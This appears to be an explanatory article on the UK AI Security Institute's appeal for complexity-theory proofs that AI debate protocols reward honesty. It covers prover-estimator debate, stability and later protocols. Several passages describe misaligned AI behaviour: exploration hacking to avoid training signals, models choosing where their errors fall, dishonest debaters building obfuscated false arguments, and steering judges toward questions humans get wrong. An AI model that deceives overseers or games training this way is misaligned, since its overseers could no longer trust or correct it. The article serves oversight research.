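# UK AISI's call for proofs that AI debate protocols are sound

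## What is UK AISI asking theorists to prove, and why?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human settles some small point at the end. Since 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has urged theoretical computer scientists to prove that the rules of such debates reward honest answers. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with two OpenAI colleagues in 2018, was AISI's chief scientist when the appeal began and publicly argued for it.

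Developers train AI models by having people rate their outputs and making highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so an expert has to check the whole document to produce a single training label. Debate is one method of *scalable oversight*, the term researchers use for ways to judge and reward AI work that people cannot check directly.

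### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version. Two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, and each trains to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running the debate. The scheme depends on the paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper offers some evidence for this claim but treats whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

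*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from code review. One AI writes a large pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) and a second AI looks for faults in it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying the library doesn't do what the coder claims. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A human can now look up the version and decide who won without understanding the pull request.

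The human in this story has seen one path through a huge tree of possible objections and replies. Irving and colleagues argue that the path is still good evidence about the whole tree because two strong opponents chose it. If the reviewer had known a better objection, the reviewer would have raised it. They compare the judge to an amateur Go player who cannot evaluate professional moves but can count the score at the end. Relying on a single path also makes debate harsher than ordinary discussion. A debater who switches to a better answer halfway through loses, because the opponent's reply was enough to defeat the first answer.

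### How theorists model a debate

To prove anything about such a game, theorists model the participants as mathematical objects. In the 2018 model, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that stays practical as questions get longer), and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues proved that optimal play then gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Alone, the same judge could solve only the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time.

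Counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Alice, the first debater, states how many primes lie below some enormous number x, and how many lie below x/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one half of the range is also false, and Bob, her opponent, points to that half. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number for primality. Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth at the start, since Bob then has no winning reply.

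That argument assumes that Bob always knows which half is false, but real AI systems have limits. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restricted the honest debaters to a polynomial number of steps. They also let the judge consult human judgement, which they modelled as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a small question and returns yes or no, because nobody has its source code. The debaters may consult the oracle too, which represents what a trained model already knows about how people judge things. Only the judge's consultations represent ratings by real people, so those are the ones to minimise.

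Several well-known theorems about checking the work of one powerful, untrusted computer no longer hold once the computation can consult a black-box oracle. Making two provers compete avoids this problem, and that is the main theoretical reason for using debate.

The two properties that theorists want to prove are easiest to state for a yes-or-no question, with Alice arguing for yes and Bob for no:

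- *Completeness*: if the true answer is yes, an honest Alice gets a yes from the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- *Soundness*: if the true answer is no, an honest Bob holds the probability of a yes down to at most s, whatever Alice does and however much computing power she has.

The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a judge who always answered yes would give perfect completeness and one who always answered no would give perfect soundness. Requiring both, with honest debaters who stay within their time limit, formalizes the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

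With these definitions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved, under suitable assumptions, that a fixed number of human judgements is enough to check any polynomial-time computation, however long it runs. In the contract example, a human would read a few sentences, whatever the contract's length. But a debater has to write out the entire argument in a form that people could in principle check line by line.

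A debate protocol sets the rules of the debate and the rewards for each side. It defines a zero-sum game, in which Alice's gain is Bob's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. Their own theorem concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where one player commits to a strategy first and the other plays a best response to it. Training on the game pushes both models towards better play, so a theorem about equilibria describes where training would end up if it went well, but does not show that it will go well.

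### What AISI wants from a proof

UK AISI's alignment team published its research agenda in May 2025, the first of a series of posts on debate that Hilton (2025) collected in *UK AISI Alignment Team*. The team planned to sketch safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and look for gaps in them. It expected many of the gaps to be well-defined problems in existing fields, which it could hand to specialists who had never worked on AI safety. A soundness proof would fill one gap in the debate sketch by showing that the training game rewards correct answers when the players play it well enough.

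In its agenda, UK AISI asks for *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a system will meet some specification if the process that produces it gets enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. UK AISI presents this as a middle course between experiments on current models, which may be too weak to establish safety, and full formal verification of a neural network, which may be too hard to achieve.

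An asymptotic guarantee also needs an argument that training converges, which it might not. In *exploration hacking*, for example, a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that the behaviour never earns a reward. Learning theory also leaves a small error rate, ε. Standard theory treats these errors as random, but a sufficiently capable model might choose where they occur.

The specification the team has in mind is honesty. Many of the ways a misaligned system could cause large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a proposed plan is dangerous. The team also thinks honesty is easier to define than most other things people might want from an AI.

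UK AISI details its requests to theorists in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a chapter of its list of research priorities. AISI states that high-assurance alignment will require formal guarantees as well as empirical observations, and hopes for concepts that would do for AI security what entropy did for information theory. The chapter has ten problems on debate, most of them about prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which one AI (the prover) breaks a claim into subclaims and the other (the estimator) gives a probability for each. The protocol is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.

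Some of the requests concern computing power. The estimator needs more than the prover, by a factor that depends on the number of subclaims at each level, the number of levels, the robustness of the argument and the acceptable error. UK AISI asks theorists to remove any one of these dependencies or prove that it is necessary. The proof that a good estimator exists also relies on an exponential-time algorithm. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable and wants a proof or a counterexample.

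AISI would also like a protocol that restores rebuttal, and perhaps cross-examination, without allowing obfuscated arguments again. In the 2018 game, each side could rebut the other, as the code reviewer did, but the estimator in the newer protocol offers only numbers.

The guarantee for an honest prover holds only if the argument has *stability*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot change the verdict on the main claim much. AISI also asked whether it had defined stability correctly. The definition in the 2025 preprint led to an error in the main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired for the 2026 version. Most real arguments have at least one fragile step, such as the initial reading of the question, where a mistake invalidates everything after it. The theorems still assume that everybody already knows the right answer at those steps, which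 AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It suspects that ruling out deliberate mistakes takes less stability than ruling out accidental ones, and wants somebody to make that precise.

A fourth problem is to prove that the model is honest, which is a weaker claim than that it is correct. The existing theorems guarantee correct answers only on questions that debate can settle, and on other questions the output could be anything. An honest model would at least give its real best guess. UK AISI's first attempt at a definition is roughly that a model is honest if nothing it could compute with little compute would do much better than chance at telling its correct runs from its incorrect ones. A theorem that only had to establish honesty might require less stability and less computing power.

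Systematic human error is the most serious problem for the oracle model. A debater could learn to steer towards questions that people reliably get wrong, so AISI asks for a protocol in which the estimator can block such questions. In the discussion under the agenda, a commenter who did not expect debate to work out asked which errors are *not* systematic once the model of the human is detailed enough, and worried that the notion of systematic error would grow to cover the whole alignment problem. A reply from UK AISI suggested assuming that humans are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions, checking whether some choice of that fraction would flip the verdict, and reporting uncertainty if it would. This approach avoids having to know where the errors are but still needs a limit on how many there are, which the team conceded is a big assumption about people.

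### How AISI made the pitch

The Alignment Project, a grant fund that AISI runs with government, corporate and philanthropic partners, launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded grants to 60 projects. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the 2025 range as £50,000 to £1 million per grant. AISI had promised a summer round, but it has since closed applications and thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

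Debate theory is a small part of what the fund covers. Of the three winning projects AISI described in its announcement, the closest to debate is at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, where one component of an AI system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Of the other two, one applies economics to the control of AI systems and the other applies physics-inspired methods to training. AISI does fund work in complexity theory, though. Irving mentioned in early 2026 that one of its grantees was using AI models to write and check proofs in the field. Open Philanthropy has also funded work in this area. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* records a $1.65 million grant from it in May 2025 for research led by Scott Aaronson on AI safety and complexity theory.

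The fund's advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of the theory of interactive proofs, and the complexity theorist Andrea Lincoln. On the fund's website, both endorse the search for provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason, as quoted by UK AISI, is that such guarantees suit situations where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure".

On 8 August 2025, Irving also posted on the forum for Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, inviting its users to a conference in London that October. In the post, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) named complexity theory among the core themes and suggested that Lean users could either harden the software that safety work depends on or formalise the mathematical results of that work. When someone asked why complexity theory was included, Irving replied with two links to the agenda.

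Irving gave a fuller answer in his keynote at the conference, which he, Lau and colleagues later wrote up in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He borrowed a device from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on which unproved assumptions are true. Irving described two for alignment. In *Adversaria*, alignment is a security problem because a capable system will find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a solution has to withstand the worst case. In *Basinland*, training has regions of good behaviour that attract nearby models, as a basin collects water, and the job is to get close enough to one of them for automated methods to do the rest. Partial solutions add up in Basinland, but in Adversaria they can be dangerous because they create false confidence.

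Nobody knows which world we live in, and the keynote invited theorists to help find out. It listed open questions that are likely to help, including whether any oversight protocol scales past human-level intelligence. In Adversaria, we would need a guarantee like soundness, which holds against every strategy a dishonest debater might try.

The keynote speaker also argued to newcomers that people have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly into a handful of approaches, while single ideas in theoretical computer science have repeatedly turned hopeless problems into easy ones. Public-key cryptography, for example, grew out of a few such ideas. A proof that alignment is fundamentally hard would also be useful, since governments could act on it.

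### Irving's case for theory

In an interview from around the start of March 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving described an approach in which researchers make plausible assumptions, prove theorems from them, use the theorems to separate methods that might work from methods that cannot, and then test by experiment whether the assumptions seem to hold. The approach would involve judgement calls at every stage, and he does not promise a proof that any AI system is safe.

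Irving objects to relying on experiments alone because today's models are too weak to show what matters. The 2018 paper described debates of perhaps dozens of rounds, but experiments so far have reached about two. He also told The Cognitive Revolution about a study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which AI debaters argued over stories that the judge could not see, while a tool verified their quotations. When the researchers switched the tool off, honest debaters still won. Irving pointed out that this cannot be the equilibrium of the game, since a debater who is free to invent quotations has no reason to lose. The models were probably bad at lying or somewhat inclined to tell the truth, and one cannot count on either in a stronger model. I see no easy way around this for the experimenters, because such a result depends on the models tested and provides little evidence about the rules.

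Theory doesn't depend on current models in this way. Its advantage, as Irving put it, is that "you can just pretend to be in the future on paper", provided you have imagined the future correctly.

By July 2026 Irving had left AISI for Resolution, a new research organisation that he cofounded and where he is chief scientist. He told 80,000 Hours that he moved because his partner is better placed in the United States. His case for theory has stayed much the same, but while at AISI he was trying to draw more people into the field, at Resolution he is betting more heavily on AI systems to do the research. Complexity theory and scalable oversight are two of Resolution's six initial areas.

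Speaking for Resolution, Irving put more weight on a phase shift that he expects as models pass human level. Below that level people can usually supervise a model's work, and above it they increasingly cannot, so none of the evidence collected below it comes from the situation that matters. He had already disagreed about this kind of extrapolation with Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper who now runs Anthropic, when both were at OpenAI. Irving's example of how it can fail is a later project, the DeepMind chatbot Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems. Sparrow was weak by current standards, and Irving grants that generalisation may improve as models do, but he doesn't think anybody should rely on it as much as AI companies are doing.

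By his account, the companies do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work, and they keep seeing this confirmed. He told 80,000 Hours that they used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but still don't. He added that they may turn out to be right about experiments, which is why he wants people to bet on both theory and experiments. The companies do some theory, though. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, who co-wrote the prover-estimator debate paper, work at Google DeepMind.

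The history of debate itself gives his argument mixed support. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, discovered obfuscated arguments through experiments rather than theory. She ran debates between people about physics problems, and one winning strategy was to build a false argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. In the 2018 model this could not happen, because the debaters could answer every question. Once Barnes had found the problem, though, it was easy to write down mathematically, and theorists could start to ask which protocols still work despite it.

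## How does prover-estimator debate work, and what has been proved about it?

Prover-estimator debate is meant to overcome the problem of obfuscated arguments, which no rule change stopped in Barnes's physics debates. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how her team changed the rules whenever a dishonest trick worked. For example, some dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and chose the meaning later, so the team let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which would not know how the debate had gone since.

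Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for building one. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that it supports her answer, then argues for the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After many repetitions, she either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. As far as they could tell, this worked on every physics question they studied.

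Factoring gives a cleaner example. Suppose N is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime, but it doesn't find the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N, where the smaller factor must lie, into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of her claims is false. He can't tell which, because someone who could do that each time the intervals were divided further would end up factoring N. If he challenges her claim about one of the intervals, that claim is probably true.

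A judge who refused to believe arguments of this kind could also reject honest ones, which can be long and depend on every one of many steps being right. A dishonest opponent can then claim, as Bob does here, that there is a mistake somewhere but that they can't say where. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point to side with the honest debater, and they thought this was probably an unreasonable requirement. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. That requires the argument to be small, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it.

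Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument, which can be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers quickly from patterns it learned in training, but for which a justification that people could check might be as long as the training set. The natural remedy is recursive decomposition, in which Alice expands only the part that Bob disputes. But this makes obfuscated arguments possible again, since Bob may not know what to dispute. The post suggested letting Bob give Alice similar subproblems with solutions he had secretly planted, to test whether she could solve that kind of problem at all. This worked in some examples and failed in others.

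### The rounds of the debate

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than having to find the flaw himself, and Alice chooses which one to examine. Both sides agree beforehand on a rule for deciding the claim from its subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of its subclaims are". A setting, ρ, fixes how robust Alice's arguments must be. In the revised paper of July 2026, a debate with d levels and q subclaims per level runs as follows.

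1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random with that probability. Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. With three subclaims there are eight combinations. These fix his *marginal probability* for each subclaim, which is the chance he gives it when the others are ignored.
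4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies the agreed rule, which yields 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. It then subtracts Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice receives the difference if she said "too low", minus the difference if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right".
5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, with Bob's marginal probability attached. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and each level is worth ρ times as much as the level before.
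6. After d levels, a human judges the last claim. The human's verdict replaces the random draw in step 4, and the stakes are now a full point.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. At the last step, Alice must supply her evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so she cannot tailor it to the point in dispute.

Step 4 gives Alice a consistency reward. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, then gives estimates for its subclaims that imply an 80% chance. If Alice said 10% was too low, she gains 0.7 on average, scaled by the level. She has to say whether Bob's first estimate is too high or too low before she sees his estimates for the subclaims.

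Bob now has a good reply in the factoring example. He gives "N is prime" a probability of 0. When Alice divides up the range, he says that exactly one of her q claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each claim a probability of 1 − 1/q. This agrees with his 0, so she gains nothing. After a second level, he gives the current claim only a 1/q² chance of being false. Alice can keep saying his probabilities are too low, and she will nearly always be right, by a tiny margin. But when she happens to have chosen the interval with the factor, she loses almost a full point, and on average her gains and losses cancel.

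### Stability

A dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a valid argument. If Alice's claim follows from q true subclaims, he can insist that exactly one is false, give each a 1/q probability of being false, and so deny the claim while being nearly right about every subclaim. Stability rules this out. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's marginal probabilities are all within ε of the truth, the verdict on the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. This ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory.

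*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates ρ with a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, she would have to be wrong about a quarter of those to lose her majority, so ρ is about 4, however many papers there are. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake overturns it and ρ is 50. For an AND of q subclaims, all of which must be true, ρ is q.

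The value of ρ also determines how often training produces a useful signal. If Bob picked subclaims at random, he might find a single flaw only once in q^d debates. In prover-estimator debate, the difference in reward between honesty and lying shrinks like 1/ρ^d, so about ρ^d debates are enough. With 99 papers per claim, a two-thirds majority and three levels, that means 64 debates rather than 970,299. For an AND, prover-estimator debate needs as many debates as picking at random.

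Many important arguments, including mathematical proofs, are ANDs, meaning that every step has to be right. The 2026 paper suggests handing those parts to a proof checker such as Lean and keeping debate for fuzzier claims. This doesn't cover long chains of reasoning in ordinary language. Irving, by then at Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "we don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments.

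### What an honest Alice can count on

The main theorem of the 2026 paper has a completeness half and a soundness half. Under the completeness half, if Alice knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim, and her argument is ρ-stable, then honest play earns her an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If the knowledge and stability conditions each fail on a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee still covers all but a fraction 2γ of them.

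A small case shows how the proof works. It has three levels of three subclaims, all true, with a majority vote at each level. ρ is 1.5, and an honest Alice facing an honest Bob earns 1/1.5⁴, or about 0.20. If Bob gives her true claim only a 10% chance, his error is 0.9. To stay consistent, he has to describe the subclaims so that the majority fails 90% of the time. Two subclaims must fail each time, so his errors on the three add up to at least 1.8, and he is off by at least 0.6 on one of them. Alice picks that one. By the same reasoning, he is off by at least 0.4 at the next level and about 0.27 at the bottom, which Alice gains when the human confirms her claim. Bob's opening lie gained him only 0.18. Telling the truth halfway down wouldn't have helped, because he would have lost the same 0.27 for being inconsistent.

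If an AND replaced the majority vote and the payments stayed the same, Bob's error would shrink by a factor of three at each level, to about 0.03 at the bottom. He would then gain 0.18 by lying and lose 0.03. Completeness therefore requires stability, meaning that Bob's error must not shrink faster than the stakes grow.

### What a dishonest Alice is up against

The soundness half of the theorem is that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η can be made arbitrarily small by making Bob large enough. If Alice always lies, P is 0, so her average reward against that Bob is at most η.

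This Bob only needs to give probabilities that are *indistinguishable* from the truth to Alice, even if he doesn't know which subclaims are false. Indistinguishable means that no test built from her own strategy gives noticeably different results, on average, for answers drawn from Bob's probabilities and for the true answers. Applying the agreed rule to the subclaims is one such test, so the consistency reward has nearly the same average as it would with the true answers. True answers always combine to the truth about the current claim, so with them the reward depends only on whether Alice can tell which way Bob's last figure was wrong. She can't, because that would also distinguish his probabilities from the truth. This leaves her with the small reward at the start, which she gets about as often as her answer is right.

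Soundness doesn't require stability, because this argument doesn't depend on how sensitive the main claim is to its subclaims. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. If developers wrongly believe that arguments in some field are stable, some honest answers in that field will go unrewarded, but a good enough Bob will still prevent false answers from being rewarded.

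Bob needs to know roughly what Alice knows. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. He added that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against. In the proof, Bob can run Alice's strategy as a subroutine at every step of his own computation.

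### How the proof builds Bob

The proof constructs Bob by *online gradient descent*, a method that makes a small correction after each mistake. Bob starts by giving every combination of subclaims the same probability. The procedure then looks for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth by more than some threshold δ. If it finds one, it shifts his probabilities slightly in the direction the test indicates, adjusts them so that they still add up to 1, and looks again. Standard theory guarantees that no test succeeds after at most about 2^q/δ² corrections. The finished Bob consists of these corrections, so the limit on their number also limits his size.

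Nobody can run this procedure, because checking whether a test separates Bob's probabilities from the truth requires the true answers. Computing those can take exponential time, and anyone who had them would not need a debate. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists and is not too large, but gives no way to find him. In practice, training would have to find him from the rewards alone.

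The construction also starts from a fixed Alice, so a different Alice may need a different Bob. The paper's second theorem therefore uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to her strategy first. Suppose she is wrong on a fraction γ of questions. Bob can then hold her to about (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1), but she could have earned at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) by being honest. Here ε is the fraction of questions on which each completeness condition may fail. If she is playing well, γ therefore cannot be much more than 2ε. The theorem allows another ε for Bob's margin η and 2ε for players who are only close to equilibrium, so Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, or more than 95% when ε is 0.01.

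Li and colleagues consider this guarantee weaker than those of earlier debate protocols. It holds on average over a set of questions, so lying might still be rewarded on any particular question. They also expect training to be less stable when Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and they have since designed a protocol without that dependence.

### How large Bob has to be

The proof bounds the size of Bob's circuit by a constant times q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question. In the earlier majority-vote example, q = 3, d = 3 and ρ = 1.5. If ε is 0.01, the margin η has to be ε/ρ^(d+1), or about 0.002. The constant is unknown, but if it were 1, the bound would be about 3.5 billion times n steps, each of which may involve running Alice's model.

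The full tree in this example has 27 leaves, so Alice could write them all out, Bob could point to a wrong one, and a human would check it. This is doubly-efficient debate, which needs no estimator.

An asymptotic result describes how the required computation grows, and a method with slower growth can still be impractical at every useful size. In this example, even if n is 1, the bound falls below the number of leaves only when the tree has 92 levels and about 10⁴⁴ leaves. More subclaims per level make this worse. For the claim with 99 papers, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁸⁹, which is why the theorem treats q as a small constant. However, the bound is an upper limit from one method of proof, and a trained Bob might do well with far less computation. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much computation training would take, and AISI has good reason to ask theorists which of its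 factors are necessary.

### The error in the 2025 version

The error that Chen, Li and Xun repaired came from the June 2025 preprint's definition of stability. In the preprint, Bob gave each probability conditional on the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims, and the definition limited the effect of errors in those conditional probabilities. The revised definition uses marginal probabilities instead.

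The two definitions differ when Bob correlates his doubts. Suppose three true subclaims go to a majority vote and Bob doubts each by 1%. If his doubts are independent, the majority fails about 0.03% of the time. But he can also arrange them so that whenever one subclaim fails, exactly one other fails with it. The majority then fails 1.5% of the time, though he still doubts each subclaim by only 1%. His conditional probabilities are now far off, because once the first subclaim has failed, he gives the second only an even chance of being true. The old definition considered only cases where every conditional probability was nearly right, so it put no limit on the error in this one. The new definition covers this case, and the value of ρ for this vote is exactly 1.5.

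The repair made some of the numbers slightly worse but the rewards much more usable. The share of correct answers at equilibrium fell from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε, and the factor 2^(2q) in Bob's size became 2^(3q). With ε at 0.01, the preprint's rules made each level worth 800 times the one before, so the opening reward for a correct answer in a three-level debate was about two trillionths of a point. Under the revised rules, it is about a fifth of a point in the majority-vote example.

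## What have theorists proved since?

In prover-estimator debate, Bob must produce probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the true ones, and the proven upper bound on his size is enormous. In October 2026, Li and three colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of stable arguments but gives Bob much less to do. Three of the four had also repaired the prover-estimator theorem.

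### Catching a lie by sampling

The new protocol relies on *fractional block sensitivity*, the quantity that turned out to equal the stability bound ρ. Suppose Alice has answered yes or no to each of her q subclaims. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all her answers in that set would reverse the verdict on the main claim. Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it must add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight of all the blocks.

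In the earlier example of a majority vote over 99 papers, suppose Alice says that 66 support her claim. Reversing any 17 of those leaves her with 49, one short of a majority, so any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. Only three such blocks fit without overlapping. Fractional weights let blocks overlap, which raises the total to 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob gets the same number from a second calculation. He gives each *subclaim* a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. Here each of the 66 papers gets 1/17 and the other 33 get 0. The two totals are always equal, by the theory of linear programming.

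A debate then runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims and answers each one. If her answers don't combine, under the agreed rule, to her answer on the claim, she loses.
3. Bob works out the weights. If they add up to more than ρ, the argument is too sensitive and Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that subclaim.
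5. After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

The following argument proves that this catches lies. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false and she survives steps 2 and 3. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Correcting all her answers in B would make the agreed rule return the true answer, the opposite of hers. B is therefore a sensitive block, so its weight is at least 1, while the total weight of all subclaims is at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice must then defend a false answer one level down. Over d levels, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

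With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and the chance of catching it at least once passes 99% after 293 debates. Bob never needs to know where the flaw is, so an obfuscated argument doesn't help Alice if it is stable. If it is unstable, she loses at step 3.

By this measure, a single fragile step does little harm, but a long list of them makes debate take more resources. If the claim also depends on having read the question correctly, that subclaim needs a weight of 1, so ρ rises from about 4 to about 5 and the chance of catching a lie falls from 1 in 64 to 1 in 125.

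Unlike the prover-estimator theorem, the guarantee is *worst-case*, meaning it holds for each individual question. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other player does, whereas prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate, and Bob follows the same sampling rule against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they ran no experiments to test it.

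The protocol avoids several difficulties that UK AISI had asked theorists to remove from prover-estimator debate. It has no estimator that needs more computing power than the prover, and Alice no longer has to estimate probabilities to know which subclaim to pursue. Bob may still need a lot of computation, because his calculation has one constraint for each sensitive block and q subclaims can have nearly 2^q such blocks. For a majority vote, though, the weights follow directly from symmetry.

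The protocol also uses more human labour than doubly-efficient debate. Each of its 293 debates ends with a human judgement, whereas doubly-efficient debate needs only one judgement but makes Alice write out all 970,299 leaves of the tree. The theorem assumes that all 293 judgements are right. If people misjudged 1% of the small questions at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the debates about 95% of the time, so a single loss would no longer prove that she had lied.

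### Why no black-box protocol does much better

Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. It holds even if the side checking Alice sees her whole tree, has an honest Bob's help, can talk to her freely and can choose each question based on earlier answers. If every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, that side needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d consultations of human judgement to keep its error rate down to ε. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% error rate, that is 63 consultations, compared with the protocol's 293.

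The proof finds a set of leaves that could overturn the main verdict but that the checkers rarely question. However the checkers spread their questions over the subclaims of one step, some sensitive block receives at most a 1/ρ share. Choosing such a block at every level yields a set of leaves that receives at most a 1/ρ^d share of the questions. Reversing the human's answers on those leaves would change the right verdict, and the checkers would usually miss the change.

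The bound counts every query to the oracle, including Bob's use of what he already knows about human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this bound because, although it asks a real person only one question, its Bob has to go through all the leaves himself.

This largely answers UK AISI's question about whether stability is the right condition. It is the right one for debates that break claims down recursively and treat human judgement as a black box. A better protocol would have to give up the black box or assume something about its structure. Giving it up entirely would mean reading the code that implements human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible, but they leave room for a milder assumption. A trained Bob might also recognise a bad subclaim at a glance, from patterns that no black-box model represents.

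### Doing without the second debater

Three MIT researchers had already tried adding structure in July 2026. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) check a single AI system with no opponent. (This is Liyan Chen, not the Lijie Chen who worked on the October protocol.) Of the new theory papers, theirs has the clearest connection to AISI's appeal. AISI's Alignment Project supported it, and it addresses Irving and his colleague Simon Marshall's 2025 demand that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety.

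A proof *relativises* if it still works when everyone involved may consult the same black-box oracle. The classic result IP = PSPACE shows that a weak verifier can check any problem in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful, untrusted prover. Its proof does not relativise, because it rewrites the computation as polynomials. That requires a description of every step, which nobody can write for a human judge. The 2018 debate theorem does relativise, but it requires a second prover.

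Chen and colleagues think debate's assumptions may be unrealistic. It needs two models of equal ability, rewards that make them argue properly, and one side that tells the truth.

Removing the opponent also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover proof system can relativise for all computations. For example, a computation might query the oracle a million times and produce the right output only if every answer is right. Without an opponent to point out a wrong answer, the verifier would have to check all million. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem in two ways.

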